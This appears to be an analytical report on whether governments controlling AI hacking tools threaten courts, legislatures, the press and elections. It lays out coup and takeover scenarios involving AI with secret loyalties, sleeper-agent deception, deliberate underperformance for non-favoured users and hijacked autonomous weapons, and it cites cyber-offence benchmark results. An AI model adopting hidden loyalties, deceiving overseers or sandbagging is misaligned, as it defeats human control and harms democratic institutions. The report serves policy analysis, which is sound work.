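# Government control of AI hacking tools and the risk to democratic institutions

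## The claim, its five premises and its terms

A country's courts, legislature, press and elections are at risk if its government wants to entrench itself and controls artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can break into computers, and the law does little to stop it from using them at home. Such a government could learn the secrets of the people able to check or replace it, or tamper with the systems they depend on, before any of them could respond.

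State hacking is older than the AI. Police forces and intelligence services have long entered phones and computers in pursuit of criminals and spies, and many governments buy the means from private companies. UK intelligence puts the number of countries that have done so at about 100, as Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*. AI systems can now do much of the skilled work, and the strongest of them are in few hands. The argument that this endangers democratic institutions has five premises:

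1. AI gives a state hacking ability that it could not get by hiring people.
2. A few officials control that ability.
3. The law does not reliably stop them from using it at home.
4. Those officials want to weaken their rivals or secure elections.
5. Such use brings power that institutions cannot undo in time.

Premise 4 is an assumption. The claim covers only officials who have the aim described in that premise, so it doesn't apply to a government without that aim, however strong its hacking tools. Deciding whether a particular government has the aim requires evidence about that government. The aim may also depend partly on having the means to achieve it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the possibility that some leaders would think of seizing power only once a clear opportunity appeared.

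The other premises need to be more precise before anyone can test them. Money already buys hacking tools, so premise 1 requires AI to add something that more staff or another contract would not. Premise 2 is about control, which a government can have without owning a model. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the company wanted to widen access, the White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). Officials who can influence who else gets a model have some control over it. But the argument requires that they be able to use the model against a political opponent, which is a greater power than keeping it from others.

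In premise 5, "in time" means before the advantage settles the next contest for power. A court ruling that an intrusion was unlawful is too late if it comes two years after the election the intrusion decided, because it upholds the law without changing who governs.

The argument is more demanding than it sounds because it needs every premise to be true. If, for illustration, we grant the motive and assume that each of the other four premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The premises are probably not independent, though. Officials determined to stay in office can rewrite the laws that restrain them, so premise 4 makes premise 3 more likely. Refuting premise 1 would refute only this argument, since a government with purchased spyware and no AI can still do an opposition considerable harm.

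### Capabilities and political effects

*Offensive cyber capability* is the ability to enter, watch, alter or disable computer systems without their owners' consent. The definition deliberately includes both legal and illegal uses, because a detective with a warrant and a secret policeman without one may use the same software. It also covers very different acts. A government might read a judge's messages to gain information, or disable a newspaper's systems just before a vote and deprive the public of its reporting.

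Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the trade in hacking tools. Its participants drew up working definitions, which appear in the UK government's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). These separate surveillance software from "destructive or disruptive" capability, meaning tools built to cause damage. They cover the commercial market but leave out tools that states build for themselves, a gap Paulus (2025) discusses in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*. They would not cover, for example, intrusion software that a government had an AI model write in-house. This report therefore uses a broader definition that applies regardless of where a tool came from.

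A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known of the flaw, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by the American research organisation RAND. RAND and the Pall Mall participants both use a slightly different definition, based on whether a fix is available. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes an "n-day", and an attacker has to look for devices whose owners have not updated. Updating does not protect against a zero-day, so even a careful opposition politician with a new phone is exposed. A government that finds such a flaw can tell the maker or keep it for its own use. If the government keeps it, its own citizens' devices stay open to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

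*Spyware* is software placed secretly on a device to read its contents or use its microphone, camera or location. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, uses the word as an umbrella term for monitoring software that secretly penetrates devices, according to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (2026). The Centre also found that Serbian law does not define spyware. The Pall Mall wording also includes software that can alter or delete what is on the device. This matters in court because, if the police can write to a suspect's phone as well as read it, a defence lawyer has reason to ask who put an incriminating file there.

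Two further terms describe political effects. *Domestic consolidation* occurs when a government weakens the institutions and rivals that could check or replace it. *Electoral leverage* is an advantage in winning or keeping office that comes from state power rather than voters' free choice. For example, a prime minister who uses state power to read the opposition's campaign plans has electoral leverage. Gaining votes by cutting taxes does not count, because that advantage depends on the voters' judgement.

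### Coups and executive aggrandizement

How much hacking could help a ruler depends on how the ruler means to take or keep power. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo sets out the main methods in a widely used typology. She defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or removal of any political institution that sustains a democracy.

A coup, in this usage, is an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In a military coup, officers oust the executive. In an executive coup, a freely elected president suspends the constitution outright and takes full power at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Executive aggrandizement is slower and usually keeps to legal forms. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, each through some kind of vote or an elected official's decree, so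 that the leader can present the change as the people's will.

Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Open-ended military coups and blatant fraud on election day also declined, while aggrandizement, "promissory" coups and strategic election manipulation grew. Promissory coups, in which the plotters promise early elections, rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. In strategic election manipulation, incumbents gain an unfair advantage long before polling day by harassing opponents, packing electoral commissions or keeping candidates off the ballot, while the election itself looks clean. Electoral leverage from hacking belongs with strategic election manipulation.

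Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is Bermeo's fullest example of aggrandizement. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts. Another law let the national intelligence agency collect information from any entity in the country without a judge's permission or later review, so the government could carry out domestic surveillance without breaking the law.

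A secret hack is not itself aggrandizement by Bermeo's definition, because it changes no institution and nobody votes on it, but it could help an aggrandizing leader prepare. Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president until 2014, sought a parliamentary supermajority by inducing members to switch sides. A president who could read members' private messages would know whom to approach and what might persuade them. Coup plotters would mostly want to disable other people's communications for a few hours, whereas an aggrandizing leader would want to monitor those communications for years. If Bermeo's trends have held, this surveillance deserves more attention than a communications blackout, though the data stop in the early 2010s.

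Moving slowly also helps the leader by weakening the opposition. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) draws on sixteen cases and concludes that gradual abuses divide and disorient oppositions. Most of those abuses were visible, and a party that does not know its leaders' phones have been hacked has even less to rally against.

Bermeo also supplies a serious objection to premise 5. Gradual backsliding leaves some institutions standing, and as long as some electoral competition continues, power "can be clawed back". The examples at the end of 2015 were Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority, and Ecuador, where Rafael Correa had announced that he would not run again. Correa did leave office in 2017, but in the same year a pro-government constituent assembly took over the Venezuelan legislature's powers. Bermeo's optimism assumes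 that competition survives, and electoral leverage damages competition. Premise 5 therefore depends on whether hacking can make elections uncompetitive, which is much harder than embarrassing a candidate.

### Three neighbouring dangers

Foreign governments also hack with AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with minimal human input. The law and policy journal Just Security cites this episode alongside a month-long, Claude-assisted theft of data from several Mexican government agencies. Criminals and lone individuals can use the same methods. Anthropic's investigators wrote in the *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that the approach they had first seen in a suspected state-sponsored campaign had spread to every class of attacker they studied.

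In those cases the victim can normally turn to the police or a national cyber security agency. But when the victim's own government is the intruder, the agency that would investigate may answer to the minister who ordered the intrusion.

The claim examined here concerns AI that does what its operator asks, which is a separate problem from AI that acts against everyone's wishes. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish loss of control over an AI system from undetected accumulation of power, which they think could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. They write about AI companies, but the distinction also applies to governments. Making a model more obedient reduces the risk of losing control over it, but not the risk that a dishonest operator will misuse it.

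A remedy for one danger can worsen another. Keeping a strong model from the public keeps it from criminals, but it also leaves fewer people with access to it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, makes this point about Anthropic's restrictions, which gave defenders time to repair their systems but also let one company decide who deserved protection. If a government agency made that decision instead, control would be just as concentrated.

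### Three invented cases

Suppose detectives ask a court for permission to hack five phones belonging to a drug gang. They tell the judge what the software can do, the judge grants permission for thirty days, and the evidence goes to trial, where the defence can contest it. Here a state uses offensive cyber capability at home, but this is not domestic consolidation, because the gang has no part in checking or replacing the government. It also fits the voluntary standards in the UK government's *Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which list the investigation of serious crime among lawful purposes and call for recorded authorisation and independent review. Brighten's *Weekly Cyber Intelligence* (2026) reports a partly similar real case in Canada, where the spy service obtained a warrant to access infected devices in the country and destroy malware belonging to two foreign-run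 networks, after a court found the measures proportionate.

Some would reject even the drug case. The European digital-rights network EDRi, in its *Spyware Document Pool*, calls spyware irreconcilable with human-rights obligations and demands a full ban. Its argument is about what intrusion does to any person's privacy, so it could be right even if the claim about democratic institutions were wrong. The two arguments overlap in one respect, because the tools a state acquires to hack gangs can also be used to hack politicians.

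Now the same police force uses the same software against the leader of the opposition, three months before an election. Officers swear that the leader takes money from the gang, though they know this is false. The judge believes them and signs a warrant that is valid on its face, and a minister receives the leader's campaign plans. The police had prior authorisation, meaning approval in advance by an independent body, but domestic consolidation still occurred, and the governing party now has electoral leverage.

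The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2025) argued in a court submission that judges cannot act as a safeguard unless they know exactly what the technology can do, and that requests should specify the capabilities, the purpose and why the intrusion is necessary. Those rules would stop police from obtaining a broad intrusion by describing it vaguely, but not by lying under oath, since a judge who fully understands the software can still believe the lie. Detecting the lie requires a later check by someone who has access to the records and no reason to protect the officers.

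For the same reason, the deceived judge does not prove that legal constraints are weak. Premise 3 concerns what usually happens, and a single warrant cannot settle that. If an inspector finds the lie within weeks and prosecutors charge the officers before polling day, the law has failed once and then worked. But if the leader never learns of the intrusion, or the prosecutor takes orders from the minister, the rule against lying to judges is not being enforced.

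In the last case, a president controls a powerful hacking system and never uses it, but lets rivals know about it, perhaps by remarking at dinner that little stays private nowadays. A legislator stops phoning a journalist, and a donor decides to sit out the election. There has been no intrusion, so there is no warrant to challenge and no log for an inspector to read. EDRi describes spyware's chilling effects on expression, association and civic participation, and in this case fear of the system is enough to cause them.

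In premise 5, "use" has to include deliberate intimidation as well as breaking into devices. Otherwise the argument would not cover this president, who gains much of the power it warns about. But a threat works because people believe it, so a president with no such system could intimidate rivals with the same remark. AI matters to this case only to the extent that it makes the threat more credible, for instance because rivals know that one system could watch all of them at once. The definition also needs a limit, or it would include every state with a competent intelligence service. This report therefore counts intimidation as use only when a leader intends to frighten rivals with the capability, not when rivals merely worry about it.

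## Why a ruler's need for other people limits power

Everyone a government hires for a hacking operation learns something about it. A minister who wants to read an opposition leader's messages needs someone to find or buy the software, someone to run it, analysts to read the messages, and usually a manager and a lawyer who know roughly what the operation involves. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If an AI system does most of the work, the minister needs far fewer people. Premise 1 is that AI gives a state something it could not get by hiring people, and this may be the ability to do the work without having to hire them.

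Political scientists explained this dependence by studying dictatorships. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, begins with David Hume's remark that an emperor could drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The moral hazard is that soldiers can turn against the dictator and use whatever they were given to crush the opposition. Only the army can defeat mass, organised and possibly violent opposition, and Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that armies exploit this position to make demands of their own. By one of Svolik's counts, cited in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers (68 percent) between 1945 and 2002.

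Some rulers try to escape the problem by keeping the army out of repression. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali relied on internal security forces instead, as The American Prospect (2012) describes, and fled the country in January 2011 amid mass protests. Secret police also have leverage. In the formal model in *Preventive Repression* (2018), the agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. Hacking an opposition party is a job for such agents. In a democracy, they are more likely to go to a court, a legislator or the press than to mount a coup, but the ruler still needs them.

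### Loyal machines and exclusive access

In an April 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine what happens when rulers no longer need other people. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that if such systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes three ways AI could remove that protection.

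An AI workforce has a *singular loyalty* if it openly obeys one person or a small group above everything else. According to the report, this is unlikely to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make government AI follow the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand obedience from military machines, and rules are hard to write for cases where the authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, a military facing a rival power hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some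 officials resign in protest, and the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead.

A *secret loyalty* is one that the AI's owners and users do not know about. According to the paper, an executive at an AI company is the person most likely to create one. In its scenario, the executive replaces human engineers with obedient AI systems, then tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which passes it on to the next. Eventually an army buys equipment that runs on one of these later models, and its tests fail to detect the loyalty. Researchers had already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although the paper describes the deception of 2025 models as basic and easy to discover.

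*Exclusive access*, the part of the report most relevant to government hacking, means that a few people can use an AI capability much stronger than anyone else's. Access could narrow because fewer organisations can afford to build the best models, because a leading developer uses AI to speed up its own research and gets far ahead of the others, or because a government merges competing projects into one. It could also narrow within a single project, since companies have good reasons to keep dangerous hacking capabilities from the public and perhaps from most of their own staff. But a chief executive can demand an exemption from those limits, and a head of state can demand one on national security grounds. Outsiders might not know how strong the restricted capability was.

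"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that these three dangers reinforce one another. AI engineers that are openly loyal to an executive can build secret loyalties into other AI systems without any human noticing. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and later whether the systems already there are loyal enough for a coup. A secretly loyal model can also create exclusive access by using its full abilities only for the person it secretly serves and underperforming for everyone else. Estimating the three dangers separately and treating them as independent would therefore understate the overall risk.

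### Hacking in the coup scenarios

Forethought's report describes several roles for cyber offence, the most dramatic of which is seizing control of autonomous weapons. Militaries are already vulnerable to hackers, but breaking into their computers does not give an intruder command of their troops. If autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, an intruder might gain control of a fighting force. Forethought gives two reasons why someone could take over enough of these weapons at once. A group with a large lead in cyber capability might find flaws in many different systems at about the same time. The systems might also share flaws if one AI developer's models had designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software. In the report's illustrative scenario, the government centralises AI development, and a president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced cyber tools for themselves.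 When the legislature opposes the president's plans, the president hacks the military's autonomous weapons, disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law and disbands the legislature.

Plotters can also hack the systems that officers rely on for information. Coups often succeed by looking as though they have already succeeded, since an officer who thinks that everyone else has gone along sees little point in resisting alone. Someone who controlled military communications could create that impression. The report describes a scenario in which officers have come to depend on one AI system for strategic advice. A few high-ranking plotters, including some of the handful cleared to use the strongest cyber tools, break into the system and have it tell the whole officer corps at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This attack needs no robots. It exploits the dependence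 that Svolik describes, because the plotters still need other officers to stand aside but can deceive them instead of winning them over.

The scenario closest to executive aggrandizement takes longer. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and gains personal use of its best systems. These systems help the governing party win landslide elections, monitor the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. The head of state then launches a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and frames a foreign power for it. The leader uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually replaces the legislature without meaningful opposition.

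The false accusation has to be believed for only a short time. A legislature voting on emergency powers the day after a blackout would depend on the executive's own agencies for most of the technical evidence. Private security firms and allied governments might later reach a different conclusion, and a court might then be willing to hear it. Whether this happened "in time", as premise 5 requires, would depend on how long the emergency powers lasted and what the leader did with them. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are likely. Forethought calls the overall risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability for this route or any other.

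### How much of this needs superhuman AI

The paper says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. This is plainly right for much of what it describes. A president can hijack a robot army only once one has been built, and replacing all the soldiers or engineers in an institution requires machines that can do all their work. Secret loyalties that pass unnoticed through several generations of models require AI that can carry out AI research with little human help.

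Other parts of the argument require much less capable AI. A false-flag attack, for instance, takes the ability to damage a power grid and a plausible lie about who did it. A capable state could already assemble a human team for that, and AI would mainly reduce the number of people who knew. Forethought also points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. A tax authority may be entitled to audit every donor to the opposition but have enough inspectors for only a few. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit even if each AI inspector were mediocre.

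The advantage of exclusive access also depends more on the gap between attacker and victim than on the attacker's absolute level of skill. An AI system that is only as good as a competent intrusion team can replace that team, and victims with no similar system for defence are no safer because a few human experts are better. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thinks cyber attack and defence may be fairly balanced as technologies, but worries that a country with the world's most powerful AI could still overwhelm everyone else's defences.

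AI has also advanced considerably since the Forethought report appeared. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei from later in 2026, treats Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The claim about courts, legislatures, the press and elections requires a government that can find out what its rivals are planning without many people knowing, which is among the least futuristic parts of the report. It does not require hacking a robot army, which these advances have brought no closer because the robots don't exist yet.

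### Erosion without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence, but its argument does not require anyone to plan a seizure of power. States have historically needed their people's labour, taxes and military service, which has given governments a reason to educate them and extend political rights. This need is weaker in a state that lives on oil revenue, where the government can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army and has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

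The paper identifies two checks on a government's use of police forces, intelligence services and armies. If a government harms its security forces too badly, or the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. Individual officers and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. It also makes the forces stronger, because AI allows far wider surveillance and might let a state predict and stop unrest before it exerted any pressure. Each step can look sensible to the officials taking it, because rival states are adopting the systems, the systems are cheaper, and AI officials do not take bribes or build their own power bases as long as someone can control them. After enough of these decisions, elections may continue but have much less effect on what the state does.

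This complicates premise 4. If Kulveit and colleagues are right in *Gradual Disempowerment*, officials who don't want to entrench themselves could still remove the human checks on state hacking for efficiency, and a later government that did want to entrench itself would inherit a security service unable to refuse its orders. In Forethought's scenarios, the ruler ends up with nearly all the power, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* politicians may come to rely so heavily on AI advice that they no longer make the important decisions either.

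*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It lists "human takeover" by whoever controls the most advanced AI among the resulting "grand challenges", alongside takeover by AI itself. Elections, court calendars and legislative sessions would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, the paper imagines the technological change of 1925 to 2025 in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that rate, a court that took two years to rule on an unlawful intrusion would rule after twenty years' worth of change at today's pace. The paper concludes that some protections, such as agreements to share power and wide access to the best AI, have to be in place beforehand. This is a strong version of premise 5, but it depends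 on a forecast about the pace of research that the rest of the argument doesn't need.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* addresses democracies more directly than the other works here. The essay came out in January 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). Amodei ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to take or hold power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. Democracies have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get round those safeguards and the norms behind them. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

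The essay applies similar reasoning to surveillance. Sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and make sense of what it found. For a government short of trusted staff, the ability to interpret stolen messages matters as much as the ability to steal them, because otherwise people would have to read them. Amodei imagines AI producing a complete list of the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Some existing rights offer little protection because their drafters assumed that surveillance would require a lot of human labour. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional to record everything people say on American street corners. For most of history, such recordings would have been useless because nobody could have sorted through them.

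Amodei runs a company that sells AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and he defends those sales in the essay. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He also lists AI companies fourth among the dangerous actors. Forethought is more worried about companies, at least over secret loyalties, where it thinks their leaders pose the greatest risk.

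Amodei and Forethought disagree more sharply about concentration. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay well ahead of China and treats abuse at home as a risk to contain along the way. Forethought accepts that centralising AI development could improve security and ease competitive pressure, but argues against it unless other risks make it necessary, because a single project would make exclusive access more likely. A government that followed Amodei's advice on foreign rivals but ignored his advice on domestic limits would be in much the position that premises 2 and 3 describe.

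### How many people can keep a secret

An illegal operation is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose *n* people know and each independently exposes it with probability *p*. The operation stays secret only if all of them keep quiet, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, with twenty people and 0.95², or about 90 percent, with two.

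The difference grows with time. If each person has a 5 percent chance of exposing the operation in any one year, the chance that it stays secret for a four-year term is about 2 percent with twenty people and 66 percent with two. A small staff therefore helps a leader who wants years of surveillance more than it helps someone planning a single night's sabotage.

The formula makes two assumptions that are false in most real governments. The first is that insiders are as willing to talk as anyone else. Rulers choose insiders for loyalty, pay them well and sometimes make them complicit. When *p* is small, the chance of secrecy depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of people who talk. Twenty people with a 0.5 percent chance each of talking give a ruler the same 90 percent chance of secrecy as two people with a 5 percent chance each. Vetting can therefore substitute for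 automation. AI adds little secrecy for a dictator who purged the security service long ago, but much more for a newly elected leader who inherits a professional civil service.

The second assumption is that insiders decide independently. People in one unit share a culture, a boss and a fear of prison, so they tend to stay silent together. Suppose that half of all units are so close-knit that nobody would ever talk, and that in the other half each member has a 10 percent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 5 percent, but a unit of twenty now keeps its secret about 56 percent of the time instead of 36. A unit of two still keeps its secret about 90 percent of the time. Cutting the staff from twenty to two still helps the ruler, but it improves the odds of secrecy by about 34 percentage points instead of 54.

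The 5 percent figure also seems too high for some organisations. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a covert programme to disrupt American political groups, and the public learned of it only after burglars from outside the bureau stole files from one of its offices in Pennsylvania. If a hundred agents knew about the programme, and each had a 5 percent chance of exposing it over those fifteen years, the chance that none of them would do so was less than 1 percent. Either very few agents knew, which is hard to believe of a programme that size, or each was far less likely to talk than the illustration assumes. Large staffs have carried out serious abuses for long periods without AI, and cases like this one count against treating the conscience of insiders as a dependable safeguard.

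Insiders can also refuse orders, but unlike leaking, refusal usually takes many people to be effective. A police chief can replace one officer who will not hack a judge, but replacing a whole department is difficult and conspicuous. AI could remove this check more completely than it removes the risk of leaks. Twenty copies of one model will respond to an order in much the same way, so a ruler who gets one copy to comply can probably get them all to comply, whereas twenty officers might argue. The same uniformity could help the judge. If a developer has trained the model to refuse illegal intrusions, and the training holds, every copy will refuse, including those that replaced officers who would have obeyed. Amodei expects trained humans to be more likely than automated weapons to object to unlawful orders. That is plausible for weapons built simply to obey, but less obvious for a model with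 firm limits of its own. However, a government that wanted to hack its judges would have strong reason to look for a model without those limits.

### Motive and opportunity

Forethought suggests that many powerful people might be opportunists, who would seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do so. It uses this point to answer the objection that a determined leader could simply remove any safeguard it proposes. If most would-be usurpers are not determined, such safeguards may still prevent most attempts.

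Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one leader in twenty would try to escape democratic checks however hard it was, and another three in twenty would try only if it looked easy. Difficulty would then deter three-quarters of the leaders who would otherwise try. A powerful and secret hacking tool might remove that difficulty and so quadruple the number who try.

Svolik's work on armies gives the idea some support. In his account, whether soldiers intervene in politics or obey civilians depends on their position. The officers who make demands are those the regime cannot do without, and they need no unusual hunger for power to do so. The leaders in Bermeo's account of backsliding fit the idea less well, because they make their own opportunities. Erdoğan, for example, spent years weakening the judiciary. Leaders who take opportunities and leaders who create them surely both exist, but it is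 hard to estimate how many there are of each, because an opportunist who never gets a chance looks the same from outside as a committed democrat.

If opportunists are common, premise 4 partly results from premises 1, 2 and 3, since a leader who has the tool, controls access to it and faces no enforceable law is more likely to acquire the motive. A government's good intentions today are then weak evidence about what it will do with a capability it does not yet have. The temptation could also begin with abuses much less serious than a coup. An official who would never suspend an election might still read one rival's messages if nobody else had to know, and would then have a new reason to fear losing office.

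## What AI adds to government hacking

Premise 1 is that AI adds something to state hacking that hiring people cannot. The evidence on it comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers gave AI models hacking tasks, and from real operations that AI companies discovered on their own services. This evidence is much stronger for some parts of an intrusion than for others.

A state intrusion involves four kinds of work. The first is finding a flaw in software that the target uses and writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The second is getting into the particular phone or network and reaching the information that matters. The third is staying hidden, perhaps for months, from security software and the target's technical staff. The fourth is going through the stolen data, which may be the largest job in a political operation. For example, a party leader's phone holds years of messages,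 and the minister wants only the few that mention the coalition talks.

### Finding flaws and getting in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published tests of the model's hacking ability the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting the model on a system cut off from the internet, along with a program and its source code. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw, then left it to work.

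In one test, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, try to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. Another test covered roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each entry point. The researchers graded the worst failure a model could cause on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated targets.

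Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but an intruder needs only one flaw in something the target uses and can keep looking until one is found. About a thousand runs of the model against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The model's reports were also reliable enough to save labour. Security contractors reviewed 198 of them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

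A less formal result bears most directly on premise 1. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. A ministry with access to such a model could do the same without employing a specialist.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to carry out the rest of the operation. To measure how well models can do this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did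 in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network attack in 3 of 10.

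These simulations were easier than real attacks. Nobody was defending the networks, the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and they started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Many local party offices and small newspapers are probably weakly defended. But much political spying targets phones, and tests on a simulated office network are little evidence of how well a model can hack them.

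### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growth of a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains.

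A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which involved ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured task lengths at a 50 percent success rate and AISI at 80 percent, so the lengths are not comparable, but the growth rates are close.

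AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The trend is based on few models, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, so the results understate what the newest models can do. The bigger problem is that the test has become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trend lines, and AISI does not know whether their results reflect a one-time jump or a faster trend.

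AISI warns against reading the curve as a forecast. But if the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law on government hacking.

### The models of late 2026

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to real conditions. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI and gave the models goals to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws for them to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the challenges Irregular had labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only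 a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". In long scenarios that require a whole operation, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent.

One of the flaws GPT-6 Astra found, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Altered messages could harm a politician or journalist under investigation more than stolen ones.

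The ability to stay hidden, by contrast, barely improved. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking because it judged that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two assessments are compatible if "well-protected" is a lower standard than "fully hardened". Most people a government might want to watch have systems that meet neither standard.

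Anthropic's models also kept improving. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) described further gains in finding flaws.

### AI in real espionage

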